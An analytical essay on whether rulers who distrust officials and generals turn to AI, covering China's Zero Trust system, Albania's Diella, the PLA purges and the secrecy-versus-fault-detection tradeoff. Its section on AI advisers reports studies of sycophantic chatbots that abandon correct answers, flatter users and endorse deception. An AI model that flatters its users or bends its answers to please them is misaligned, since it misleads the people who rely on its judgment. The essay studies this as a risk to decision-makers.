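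Remote operators may be less likely than soldiers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Civilians in Manila prayed in front of the marines' vehicles and offered them food, but a crowd cannot talk to an operator in a distant bunker. The operator can still see people on his screen, though, and he can miss on purpose or claim that he lost the signal, much as the marine colonel stalled when he was supposed to shell the camp. Detailed records would make such excuses harder to keep up, provided that the ruler trusts whoever reads them.

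So the ruler would probably come to fear his operators and technicians, and he could apply his old methods to them. He could set up rival control centres, or divide the work so that no one crew can both arm a drone and fly it. Both precautions require more people, and if he doesn't trust enough people to fill the posts, he will again have to rely on some he doesn't trust.

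## Officials watched by machines or replaced by them

Tax inspectors, judges and procurement officers can steal from a ruler, mislead him and quietly ignore his orders, though they can't overthrow him by force. If he distrusts them, he can keep them and use AI to watch them, or give their work to the AI. Watching them may be enough for him, which would leave him much less reason to replace them.

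### Why watching may be enough

Watching officials is technically easier than replacing them. A system that catches only half of the officials who take bribes may still deter many others, but a system that gets half of all tax bills wrong is useless. Watching also lets the ruler keep controlling officials through punishment, which doesn't work on machines.

In the simple model of the ruler's choice, the fearful ruler would accept 4 extra units of damage from a machine's errors. If surveillance cuts the chance that a person will betray him from 5 percent to 2 percent, he would accept only 1 extra unit. If it cuts the chance to 1 percent, the same as the machine's, he has no reason to accept a machine that makes more mistakes.

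A ruler may even prefer officials with something to hide. In *Blackmail as a Tool of State Domination* (2001), the political scientist Keith Darden argued that President Leonid Kuchma of Ukraine tolerated corruption among officials while his security services kept records of it, so that he could threaten them with prosecution if they disobeyed. A ruler who governs this way could use AI to build better files on his officials, but replacing them with AI would leave him worse off because he could not blackmail it.

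But surveillance can make replacement more attractive. If a system uncovers far more wrongdoing than the ruler expected, he may decide his officials are worse than he thought. Surveillance also needs digital records of permits, payments and decisions, which engineers could later use to train AI replacements.

### China's Zero Trust

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal discipline bodies developed an AI system for watching officials, which its researchers called Zero Trust. According to the South China Morning Post report *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (Chen, 2019), the system could search more than 150 protected central and local government databases. It used them to map officials' social relationships and to look for warning signs, such as an unusual rise in savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the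 name of a relative or friend. It then estimated how likely an official was to be corrupt and alerted the authorities if the estimate passed a set threshold.

The people who used Zero Trust said they did not let it judge anyone. A researcher told Chen that the system was usually right but bad at explaining its conclusions. Zhang Yi, a discipline official in Ningxiang, in Hunan province, said his agency used the system's results only as a reference and that humans always made the final decision. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems that governments use on their populations, in countries ranging from the United States to China. Such assurances deserve some caution because the study found that human oversight can become meaningless when users do not comply with it.

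Chen reported that Zero Trust had caught 8,721 government employees since 2012 for misconduct such as embezzlement, nepotism and misuse of public funds. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. In roughly the same period, the party disciplined an estimated 1.4 million or more of its members and government employees, so Zero Trust can account for only about 0.6 percent of the total.

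But the system ran in only 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of China's administrative area. If 1 percent of the 50 million people on the government payroll worked there, that is half a million people, and Zero Trust caught about one in 57 of them. This estimate casts doubt on the claim in Chen's article that the system evaluated millions of government workers. All these figures about Zero Trust come from that article, which relies mostly on unnamed people who worked on the project.

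The developers had put the system in fairly poor and isolated places to avoid large-scale resistance, especially from the most powerful officials, but they still met resistance. The researchers told Chen that Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan, had decommissioned it. There is little evidence about why. One researcher said that these governments "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology", and none of the local authorities answered Chen's request for comment.

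Officials could obstruct such a system in several ways. A discipline official in Xiushui county, in Jiangxi province, said no officials were willing to hand over the data it needed, though they usually complied after some pressure. Some objected that no law or regulation allowed a computer to search sensitive databases. The project also depended on the cooperation of experienced inspectors, who had to spend many hours labelling suspicious patterns in old records. Because local discipline inspectors in China answer partly to the party committee of the place they inspect, the officials with the most to lose could influence whether the system stayed in use.

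The national leadership could probably have overruled three local governments in Hunan if it had cared enough, but nothing in Chen's account suggests that it tried. Zero Trust is therefore good evidence that officials can block a machine the ruler supports only half-heartedly, but weaker evidence that they can block one he is determined to install.

The party kept the idea behind Zero Trust, whatever became of the system itself. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) described an anti-corruption campaign that used AI tools such as DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. According to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, President Xi Jinping called for more anti-corruption tools in January 2025, and new guidelines followed. The same month, inspectors in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, an administrator of state assets, after AI flagged possible misconduct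 in several public tenders. State television later said that he had taken bribes from bidders and acted as a middleman in bribing the tenders' reviewers.

Checking tenders is a narrower task than examining officials' savings and friendships, and it probably gives powerful people less reason to resist. The party checks tenders because it distrusts the people who run them, but Wang Rongfei, who works on such cases locally, said the reason for using a machine was that there were too many tenders for people to look at every one.

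### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government claimed to have gone further and given a machine a minister's job. Albania is a democracy, and Prime Minister Edi Rama had no obvious reason to fear a coup. He argued that a machine would be impartial.

The system, Diella, started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use a government website. That September, Rama presented it as minister of state for AI and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible", as DW reports. Parliament watched a recording in which an avatar in traditional Albanian dress said it had no personal ambitions or interests.

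Diella is not legally a minister. The president's decree appointing the cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", and 39 opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant provisions. The court dismissed their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court described Diella as a platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently. Officials remain responsible for anything they do through AI.

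Two dissenting judges would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The court found it had no jurisdiction to review the request on the grounds the opposition had chosen, according to ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke*, so the majority did not declare the appointment constitutional.

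There is no public evidence that Diella has decided any tender. In September 2026, a year after its appointment, the head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was still in development, and its managers had barely finished writing the technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). In November, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. The government's account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, describes a plan in which Diella will assemble each company's file from more than 40 public registers and oversee the specifications, spending limits and evaluation of bids, while people will still make the decisions. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, and said that anyone with concerns could check the process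 by hand, according to *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating officials at the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which developed and manages Diella. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that in December 2025 prosecutors obtained security measures against eight people, including the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy. They accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. These details come from an Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project investigation, summarised in IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces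 corruption investigation* (2026).

As of August 2026, prosecutors had charged several of the suspects but indicted none, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. ABC Color also reports no sign that anyone used Diella itself to commit irregularities. By mid-November, Karçanaj had lost her post and had to report to the prosecutors, according to *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj, paraqitet në SPAK për dosjen e tenderave*.

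Prosecutors suspect that the agency's officials favoured certain companies by setting unlawful criteria. If the accusations are true and Diella had been evaluating the bids, it would have picked the same winners by applying those criteria perfectly, and it would not have detected that a competitor had dropped his appeals because someone threatened to kill him.

Albania's prosecutors could arrest the head of a government agency, and the opposition could challenge the prime minister's decree in court. An autocrat who bought a similar system would face neither check, and its operators might keep rigging tenders as long as he trusted them. But Diella is weak evidence about why autocrats would want such systems. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the European Commission's annual reports regularly criticise corruption in its public procurement. Rama therefore had a reason to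 showcase an impartial machine even if he trusted all his officials.

### Advisers that agree with the ruler

A ruler who keeps his officials may still want a machine's advice, because those officials are afraid to tell him the truth. In 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used chatbots for a second opinion. A ruler whose ministers praise everything he does needs a second opinion far more.

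*Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that the autocrat will be disappointed. Farrell and his colleagues accept that AI seems to offer autocrats a valuable way to learn what people want without letting them vote or speak freely. But a learning system finds patterns in the data it receives, and fear and censorship have already distorted an autocracy's data. Democracies have distorted data too, and Farrell and his colleagues also worry about what AI will do to them. But in a democracy, a free press, an opposition and elections expose at least some of the government's mistakes, while an autocrat has silenced most of the people who could correct his mistakes. He acts on the system's output, and his actions shape the data it learns from next.

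Suppose two provinces have equal numbers of dissidents, but the ruler distrusts the first and sends 60 percent of his police agents there. If every agent finds the same number of dissidents, 60 percent of the recorded cases will come from that province. A system that assigns agents in proportion to past cases will keep 60 percent of them there indefinitely, and each year's figures will seem to confirm the ruler's suspicion. If the system instead concentrates agents on apparent trouble spots, for example by assigning them in proportion to the square of past cases, the first province's share will rise to 69 percent in the second year, 84 percent in the third and 96 percent in the fourth, even though the provinces still have equal numbers of dissidents.

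*Spirals of Delusion* makes an argument about incentives and data but does not measure any ruler's mistakes. Autocrats deceived themselves long before AI, as Mao did about the harvest. AI makes this problem worse only if it is less accurate than the frightened officials it supplements, or if the ruler believes it more readily than he believes them.

Chatbots can mislead a ruler even when their data are good, because they are often sycophantic. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions when users questioned its answers.

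In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues tested three later models on mathematical and medical questions. The models gave way to the user in about 58 percent of cases. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5 percent of all cases, and a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 percent. A ruler would want an adviser that sometimes changed its answers, so the changes from right to wrong should worry him more.

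Users also seem to like being flattered. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right, rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. If a ruler reacts the same way, he may choose the worse of two AI advisers because it flatters him.

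Developers have since worked to reduce sycophancy, and newer models may do better on these tests, but an autocrat's engineers could easily bring it back. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it later said that a new training signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed. Engineers who adjusted a model until the autocrat stopped complaining about it would likewise be tuning it to please its user, and they might be too frightened to do anything else.

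Flattery is at least easier to detect in an AI model than in a minister. An aide can ask a model about an invasion in two separate sessions, once as if the ruler favoured it and once as if he opposed it, and compare the answers. This wouldn't work on a minister, who would remember the first conversation. But the test only helps if the ruler wants the comparison and has an aide who dares to show it to him.

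### Data that officials cannot edit

Farrell, Newman and Wallace's argument is less convincing when the data come from instruments rather than frightened people. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then party secretary of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that he judged the economy by electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because the official output figures were unreliable. Zero Trust could also use satellite images to check whether an official had pocketed the money for a village road.

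In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Michael Greenstone and colleagues measured how much a ruler can gain by using machines to monitor officials. China had automated its air pollution monitors, city by city, so that their readings went straight to the central government. As soon as a city switched, its reported level of PM10, a measure of particles in the air, rose by an average of 35 percent, and it stayed higher. It rose because local officials had been understating pollution, not because the air had suddenly become dirtier.

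Officials can still interfere with the instruments. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into pollution monitors to lower the readings, and a court later convicted them. But they had to get into the monitoring stations, which is riskier than writing down a false number.

Instruments are also much better at measuring smog than loyalty. Phone records and bank transfers may reveal something about an official's intentions, but a plotter who knows the ruler collects them can leave his phone at home and pay in cash. Where instruments work, they weaken the case for replacing officials. China's automatic monitors gave Beijing more accurate figures while officials kept their jobs and people still decided what to do about the smog.

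## China's military purges and its turn to AI

Beijing could get around dishonest city officials by installing automatic pollution monitors, but President Xi Jinping has no similar way to measure his generals' loyalty. Since 2023 he has removed dozens of the most senior officers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Over the same period, the PLA has asked companies for AI to help with almost everything it does. China is the best-documented case of a ruler who distrusts his subordinates while his government invests heavily in AI, although that alone does not show that one causes the other.

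### The purges since 2023

Xi commands the PLA through the Central Military Commission, which he chairs. In 2022 he appointed six other men to it, and five have since been purged. The first was Li Shangfu, the defence minister, in 2023. According to Chiang Rai Times' *China's Military Purge* (2026), Li and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe, recently received suspended death sentences for bribery.

The party suspended Miao Hua, who ran the Central Military Commission's political department, in 2024. He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen, disappeared from public view in March 2025. That October the defence ministry announced that the party had expelled both men and seven other senior generals, the largest single purge of senior officers since China's reform era, according to CNA's *China names new Central Military Commission vice chair amid ruling elite's biggest*. Xi Jinping had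 known many of the purged commanders since he was an official in Fujian province. Analysts in CNA's *Fall of the 'Fujian clique'* concluded that he was willing to break up even factions that had seemed loyal to him.

On 24 January 2026 the ministry announced that it was investigating Zhang Youxia, China's top general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department, who was responsible for planning operations. They lost their seats on the commission on 28 August, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026), and the party expelled them on 21 September. Xinhua's brief English notice, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military for serious discipline, law* (2026), mentions only serious violations of discipline and law. The leadership also accused them of disloyalty, corruption and dereliction of duty, according to The Straits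 Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026).

That left only Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, on the seven-seat commission. Zhang Shengmin made his career in political work and became the military's chief anti-corruption investigator. He did once command a platoon, according to UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo*.

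The purge reaches far below the commission. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged between 2022 and February 2026. CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* adds 65 more who are missing or may have been purged, because they did not appear at meetings they should have attended. Fravel, in *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, compares these 101 officers with the roughly 176 posts at the top of the PLA. Xi has refilled some of those posts, and some may have lost more than one holder, so the comparison does not mean that more than half are empty.

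In late October 2026 the party's Central Committee met for four days. It promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body between such meetings, and confirmed the expulsion of 33 civilian and military leaders, according to ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026). Sixteen of the 33 were generals, according to Khaama Press' *China's Record Party Purge*. Only 279 of the 376 members and alternates elected in 2022 attended. In NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo and seeks to strengthen* (2026), the political analyst Neil Thomas calculates that this was the lowest attendance rate since Mao's time. By 18 November four major generals had also resigned from the national legislature, prompting speculation that they were under investigation, according to Okezone News' *China Luncurkan Fase Baru Kampanye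 Antikorupsi, Pejabat Tinggi hingga Jenderal Militer Ikut* (2026).

### What the PLA has asked companies to build

The best evidence about the PLA's plans for AI comes from its requests for proposals, in which it describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick these requests out of a larger collection, then read a large subset by hand.

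The study focuses on command and control, communications, computing, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting. Probasco and colleagues do not report how many requests fall into each category, because some are too vague to classify and others belong in several. So when they describe an emphasis on one area, they are giving an impression from their reading.

Many of the requests were for decision-support systems, software that analyses information and proposes options while a person formally decides. The PLA wanted programs to collect news, social media posts and business data from around the world and predict political tensions or unrest. Another request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests were also for software to find submarines and other undersea objects, and several were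 for tracking satellites. Others were for tools to make and detect deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, recordings or videos.

Some requests suggest that the PLA is worried about its own people. One was for "scoring of and early warning about personnel", based on how many dangerous websites they had registered on and how dangerous those sites were. These included gambling, loan and pornography sites, which could expose a soldier to blackmail. Another was for a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people. However, Probasco and colleagues often could not tell whether the PLA meant to watch its own members, Chinese civilians or somebody else. Armies that don't fear a coup also look for soldiers whom a foreign spy might blackmail.

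The requests show only what the PLA wanted to try. Most had small budgets, many set deadlines of three to six months, and the researchers found no orders for major weapons. The researchers had no access to classified requests and could not find out whether the products worked or the PLA adopted them.

### From distrust of officers to trust in software

*China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, comes closer to the argument that distrust leads to delegation. It says that Beijing's political and military leaders distrust the PLA's chain of command and fear that it could not keep up in a fast-moving conflict. It adds that the PLA may be tempted to use decision-support systems in place of its weak and inexperienced officers.

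The claim about distrust does not come from the 9,000 requests. The CSET study similarly says that the PLA may want these systems because it does not trust its officers' decision-making skills, citing an earlier *Foreign Affairs* essay by Bresnick. The claim is still plausible. Chinese military media have complained for years about the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so few of its officers have had a chance to prove themselves.

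All of this concerns officers' competence, whereas Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, deals with their loyalty. The National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute, published her study a few days after the October 2025 expulsions. She predicts that if corruption continues to plague the PLA's high ranks, particularly in the services that matter most to its key missions, its leaders could turn to AI-enabled command and control "as a means to overcome potential disloyalty". Corruption does seem to have continued, since the party has expelled many more generals for it. But Nouwens says only that the leaders could do this, and she describes AI-enabled command as a distant prospect. Chinese researchers see serious obstacles to it, including political risk, unreliable systems and a shortage of trustworthy data.

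Decision-support software is also a much better remedy for incompetence than for disloyalty. It may help a loyal but mediocre general choose a sensible plan, but it would help a disloyal general in the same way. To protect Xi from disloyal officers, the software would have to do more, such as report each commander's decisions to Beijing or let Beijing give orders directly to units in the field. A system that controls 80 aircraft at once could also reduce the number of officers Xi has to trust. The CSET study doesn't show that the PLA asked for any of these systems to guard against disloyalty.

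### Who should command, according to PLA Daily

In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) looked for signs that the PLA's newspaper was preparing its readers for machines to replace commanders, and found almost none. One might expect such signs if Xi were planning that change.

Jaehwan Lim, who studies Chinese politics at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. He used Chinese keywords to select roughly 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control, then searched their full text for combinations of words that indicated particular themes. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human commander, rather than a machine, the final decision or the responsibility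 for it. Word matches alone determined the categories, so the results measure how often certain phrases appeared, not what each article meant in context.

The newspaper published 45 articles affirming the commander's final authority over AI-enabled operations in 2018 and 153 in 2025, 3.4 times as many. Much of this increase reflects its growing interest in AI. The number of articles that mentioned AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share affirming the commander's authority went from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent. The number that linked AI to command roughly tripled, so the share of those affirming his authority barely changed. Lim's figures are therefore better evidence that the newspaper has kept to its position than that it has become more worried about machines.

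The articles accept using AI to sort information, draft options and advise, but almost never support replacing the commander with it. One from 2025 argued that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. DT Next reports on a similar article that favored a model where "humans plan and AI executes". Lim found that arguments for human command referred to military operations well over 20 times as often as to party control. He warns against reading too much into this ratio, because officers can use professional language to defend their position against political interference.

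Lim concludes that if AI is replacing weakened commanders, the leadership is imposing this against the PLA's stated position. But Xi chairs the commission that publishes the newspaper, so he could presumably change its position. He may have no plan to replace commanders, or he may see no advantage in announcing one to officers who could obstruct it. The articles are consistent with both explanations.

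The newspaper's position also leaves Xi free to give AI a large role. A human would still make the final choice if a system gathered every report, prepared every option and sent them all to Xi. He could even accept the rule that humans plan and AI executes, because many of the officers he has reason to fear are the ones who carry out the plans. Lim's articles mostly refer to commanders on the battlefield, so they were probably not written with this in mind.

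### How frightened officers could mislead the software

Lim's most important argument is that the purges could ruin the systems meant to make up for them. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to report that his unit is ready for war whether it is or not. His report goes up the chain of command and into a database. Software that is trained on that database, or uses it to recommend a plan, treats any exaggeration as fact. The result may look more objective than the officer's word because it comes from a computer. Farrell, Newman and Wallace made a similar argument about autocracies in general, but Lim applies it to particular kinds of military software.

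Suppose one brigade has 80 percent of its vehicles in working order and reports 85 percent. Another has only 60 percent in working order but reports 95 percent, because investigators have just arrested its previous commander and his successor is afraid. Software that relies on these reports will send the weaker brigade. Because some commanders are more afraid than others, the error is much harder to remove than a uniform one. If both brigades had exaggerated by 10 points, the software would still have ranked them correctly, and engineers could have worked out the error by inspecting a few vehicles.

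Systems that work mainly from sensor data are far less exposed to officers' false reports. A program that identifies submarines from sonar recordings or finds ships in satellite images does not need an officer's opinion of his own unit, though frightened officers could still mislead their superiors about how well the program performs. The danger is greatest for software that uses readiness assessments, logistics data and personnel records, which is also the software a leader would need most if he wanted to rely less on his commanders.

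The PLA could reduce the problem by checking reports against data from instruments. Fuel consumption, engine hours and photographs can expose a brigade that claims to have trained but never left its base, much as automatic monitors exposed false pollution figures. Such data would be less useful for judging whether the brigade's officers can improvise when a plan fails.

China's leaders know that units lie about their readiness. In disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025, the commission warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim found about 340 *PLA Daily* articles that connected AI with training data or data quality, including nine in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. The Chinese term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the next six months. Well over a hundred articles discussed AI alongside data integrity,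 but none connected this with the pressure that a purge puts on officers to lie.

Lim tried several searches before concluding that the connection was missing. He suggests that either the PLA's experts have not noticed the problem or they cannot criticise the chairman's purges in his own newspaper. Open sources cannot show which is right. Lim argues that even if the experts understand the problem, they cannot debate it in their own press or develop a shared way of dealing with it. They could discuss it in classified reports, but an officer might be nearly as reluctant to sign one.

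*PLA Daily* allows its contributors to criticise AI for flattery. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports on a June 2026 article that called AI models' tendency to cater to their users a "severe threat". The article warned that such models could distort assessments, ignore alternatives and confirm what a commander had already decided. A subordinate who fears his commander can do the same damage, but explaining why he is afraid would be much more sensitive than criticising software.

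### Disloyalty, incompetence and the United States

Distrust of officers' loyalty explains some features of the purges well. Lim describes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. A leader concerned only with fighting ability would have had a strong reason to keep them. CSIS found that Xi has also removed many generals he promoted himself. Neil Thomas, cited by UA.News, thinks Xi's priority in the armed forces is political loyalty, but says he cares about readiness too.

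The official charge of disloyalty is weaker evidence than it sounds, because party announcements routinely accuse corrupt officials of being disloyal and dishonest to the party. The reported charges mention factions, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*, but not a planned coup. A leader might still fear a network of generals who owe their careers to one another, even if they have not plotted anything.

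Other evidence suggests that Xi is worried about competence. An analysis in China Leadership Monitor of the careers of more than three dozen senior officers who had lost their posts since July 2023 concluded that Xi's main goal was to improve the PLA's readiness and that factional politics explained less. A general who sells promotions or buys faulty equipment weakens the army even if he is loyal to its leader. Some analysts think Zhang and Liu clashed with Xi over how quickly the PLA could learn to conduct joint operations, in which the services work together. A disagreement like that could make a leader doubt his generals' competence, their obedience or both.

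The distinction between incompetence and disloyalty matters because a cautious ruler would also use more AI if his officers were inexperienced. In the simple model of the ruler's choice, incompetence raises the expected harm from human mistakes, which anyone who wants to win a war should take into account. Only distrust of loyalty raises the estimated chance of betrayal. If Xi wants AI because his officers lack experience, his choice is not evidence that fear of betrayal made him delegate. The purges blur the distinction by removing experienced officers, so he may now have more incompetence to make up for partly because he feared disloyalty.

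Rivalry with the United States explains most of the procurement evidence better than distrust of either kind. Probasco and colleagues noticed that the procurement emphasized countering American strengths, especially at sea and in space. A program that finds American submarines doesn't protect Xi from his own generals. The United States, whose presidents have little reason to fear a coup, is also developing AI for targeting and command.

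Chinese military writings fit this explanation too. RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, along with statements by senior officers. It found that the PLA considers adopting AI essential to matching or exceeding American military capabilities by mid-century. Chinese defence scholars writing between 2020 and 2022 saw AI as a unique opportunity to catch up with or surpass the United States, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. In April 2026, *PLA Daily* urged the PLA to integrate AI faster, citing its use in the American and Israeli campaign against Iran (Liu 2026).

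The timing also counts against the idea that the purges caused the turn to AI. China's national AI plan of 2017 already called for using AI to support military command and decision-making. The requests in the CSET study date from 2023 and 2024, when Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli and He Weidong were still in office. Distrust could have come before the purges, and Xi had already carried out an anti-corruption drive in the PLA between 2012 and 2015. But rivalry with the United States would probably have led China to buy most of this technology even if Xi had trusted every general.

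Fear of disloyalty could still affect how the PLA uses the AI systems it buys. The same decision-support system can help a theatre commander run his own campaign or help Xi's staff run it instead. The published procurement requests rarely give enough detail to show which use the PLA intends.

### What the documents cannot show about Xi

None of these documents records why Xi wants AI in the armed forces. The requests for proposals describe products, and the charges against the generals are what the leadership chose to make public. *PLA Daily* prints what the commission permits. According to ABC Color, Xi complained in a January speech, published in a party journal on 15 October 2026, that people failed to carry out some directives or carried them out wrongly. This is good evidence that he is dissatisfied with his subordinates, but ABC Color's report does not mention replacing them with machines.

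Lim suggests that Xi may be betting on AI to make up for the damage his political control has done to the PLA. Lim's best evidence is that Xi has left the commission's seats empty. In August, Lim pointed out that the Central Committee could fill them in a single meeting. The committee met in October and named nobody. That fits Lim's view that Xi can tolerate the vacancies, either because he values political reliability more than readiness or because he and his personal staff now exercise the commission's operational authority.

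It does not show that Xi expects AI to do the missing generals' work. He may not have found five officers he trusts, or he may be waiting for the party congress in the second half of 2027, which will choose new leaders anyway. Lim's wager will look less likely if Xi then fills the commission with experienced commanders and gives them real authority. The case for it will be much stronger if he leaves the seats empty, or fills them with officers who have little authority while software sends more decisions directly to his own staff.

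## How fear of leaks leaves few people who understand the system

If software lets a ruler bypass his generals, the engineers who maintain it may be able to harm him as much as the generals could. Suppose the software estimates how likely each general is to betray the ruler. An engineer could sell a copy to a foreign intelligence service, or publish the estimates so that every general could see his own. The engineer could also sabotage the software so that it fails on a particular day, or lower the estimate for a general he is plotting with.

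The ruler's obvious precaution is to let fewer people know how the software works, which is how most governments treat secrets. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (Lexis China, 2024) defines state secrets partly as matters that only a limited number of people may know. Governments also compartmentalise secrets, so that each person sees only the part they need for their job. One team might collect phone records, another might train the model on them, and a third might decide how high a score must be before it is reported to the ruler. A defector from one team could then give away only part of the system.

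### Faults between compartments

Compartments make some faults very hard to find. Suppose the team that collects phone records adds calls from a military hospital without telling anyone. The records now show officers with sick relatives making many short calls at odd hours, and the model treats these as a sign of plotting. The records are accurate and the model works as its trainers intended, so each team's tests pass. Only someone who knew about both the hospital calls and the model would see what had gone wrong.

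Managers of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, similarly did not tell most workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, what the uranium was for. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a colleague from the Los Alamos bomb laboratory found them storing it in ways that could have started a nuclear chain reaction. Officers at the plant knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought they would never have that much in one place, but a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction when it is dissolved in water. Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the physics, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

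Secrecy also discourages people from reporting errors. An engineer who notices something odd may not be allowed to describe it to the person who could explain it, and a security officer may ask why he was looking. Secrecy makes repairs harder too. According to BTW Media's *China revises law on state secrets for data security and restrictions*, the revised Chinese rules call for internal technicians to repair equipment that handles state secrets. That keeps outsiders away from the equipment, including the manufacturer's engineers, who may know it best.

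*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that AI companies, which often use new systems internally before releasing them, are likely to discover security and safety problems in those systems only after something fails.

### How many people should know

Suppose that each of n insiders leaks with a probability of 2 percent and spots a given fault with a probability of 5 percent, all independently. Then

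chance of a leak = 1 − 0.98^n

chance that somebody spots the fault = 1 − 0.95^n

| People who know the system | Chance of a leak | Chance that somebody spots the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 23% |
| 8 | 15% | 34% |
| 30 | 45% | 79% |
| 50 | 64% | 92% |

When n people already know the system, one more adds 0.02 × 0.98^n to the chance of a leak and 0.05 × 0.95^n to the chance of finding the fault. The second number shrinks faster than the first, so eventually another person does more harm than good. If a leak would hurt the ruler as much as an undetected fault, he should stop at 30 people. If a leak would hurt him twice as much, he should stop at 8. If it would hurt him more than two and a half times as much, even the first person is not worth the risk, and he will keep only as many as he needs to run the system.

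A ruler who overestimates how often people leak will also admit too few people. If he thinks each person has a 4 percent chance of leaking and considers the two harms equal, he admits 22 people, while a cautious principal who knows the risk is 2 percent admits 30.

The model's estimate for large teams is probably too high, because people with the same training tend to miss the same faults. Suppose nobody on the team could spot 40 percent of faults, but each member still caught 5 percent of all faults on average. Fifty people would then have a 59 percent chance of catching a given fault, instead of 92 percent, while five would have a 21 percent chance, instead of 23 percent. Cutting a team of engineers with similar training therefore reduces a ruler's chance of finding faults by less than the table suggests.

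Leaks are also correlated. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the employer stops paying wages, in which case each person has a 10 percent chance of leaking, and that nobody leaks otherwise. Each person's average chance of leaking is still 2 percent, but the chance of at least one leak among fifty people falls from 64 percent to 20 percent. In that case the ruler would do better to pay the wages than to dismiss 45 people.

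Which people the ruler keeps matters as much as how many. If he picks five loyalists who each have a 1 percent chance of leaking but only a 2 percent chance of spotting the fault, the overall chance of a leak falls to 5 percent and the chance that anyone spots the fault falls to 10 percent. Five outstanding engineers, each with a 20 percent chance of spotting it, would between them find it two times in three. But Egorov and Sonin's model suggests that a ruler with a lot to lose may be afraid of those engineers.

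### Three leaks from Chinese companies

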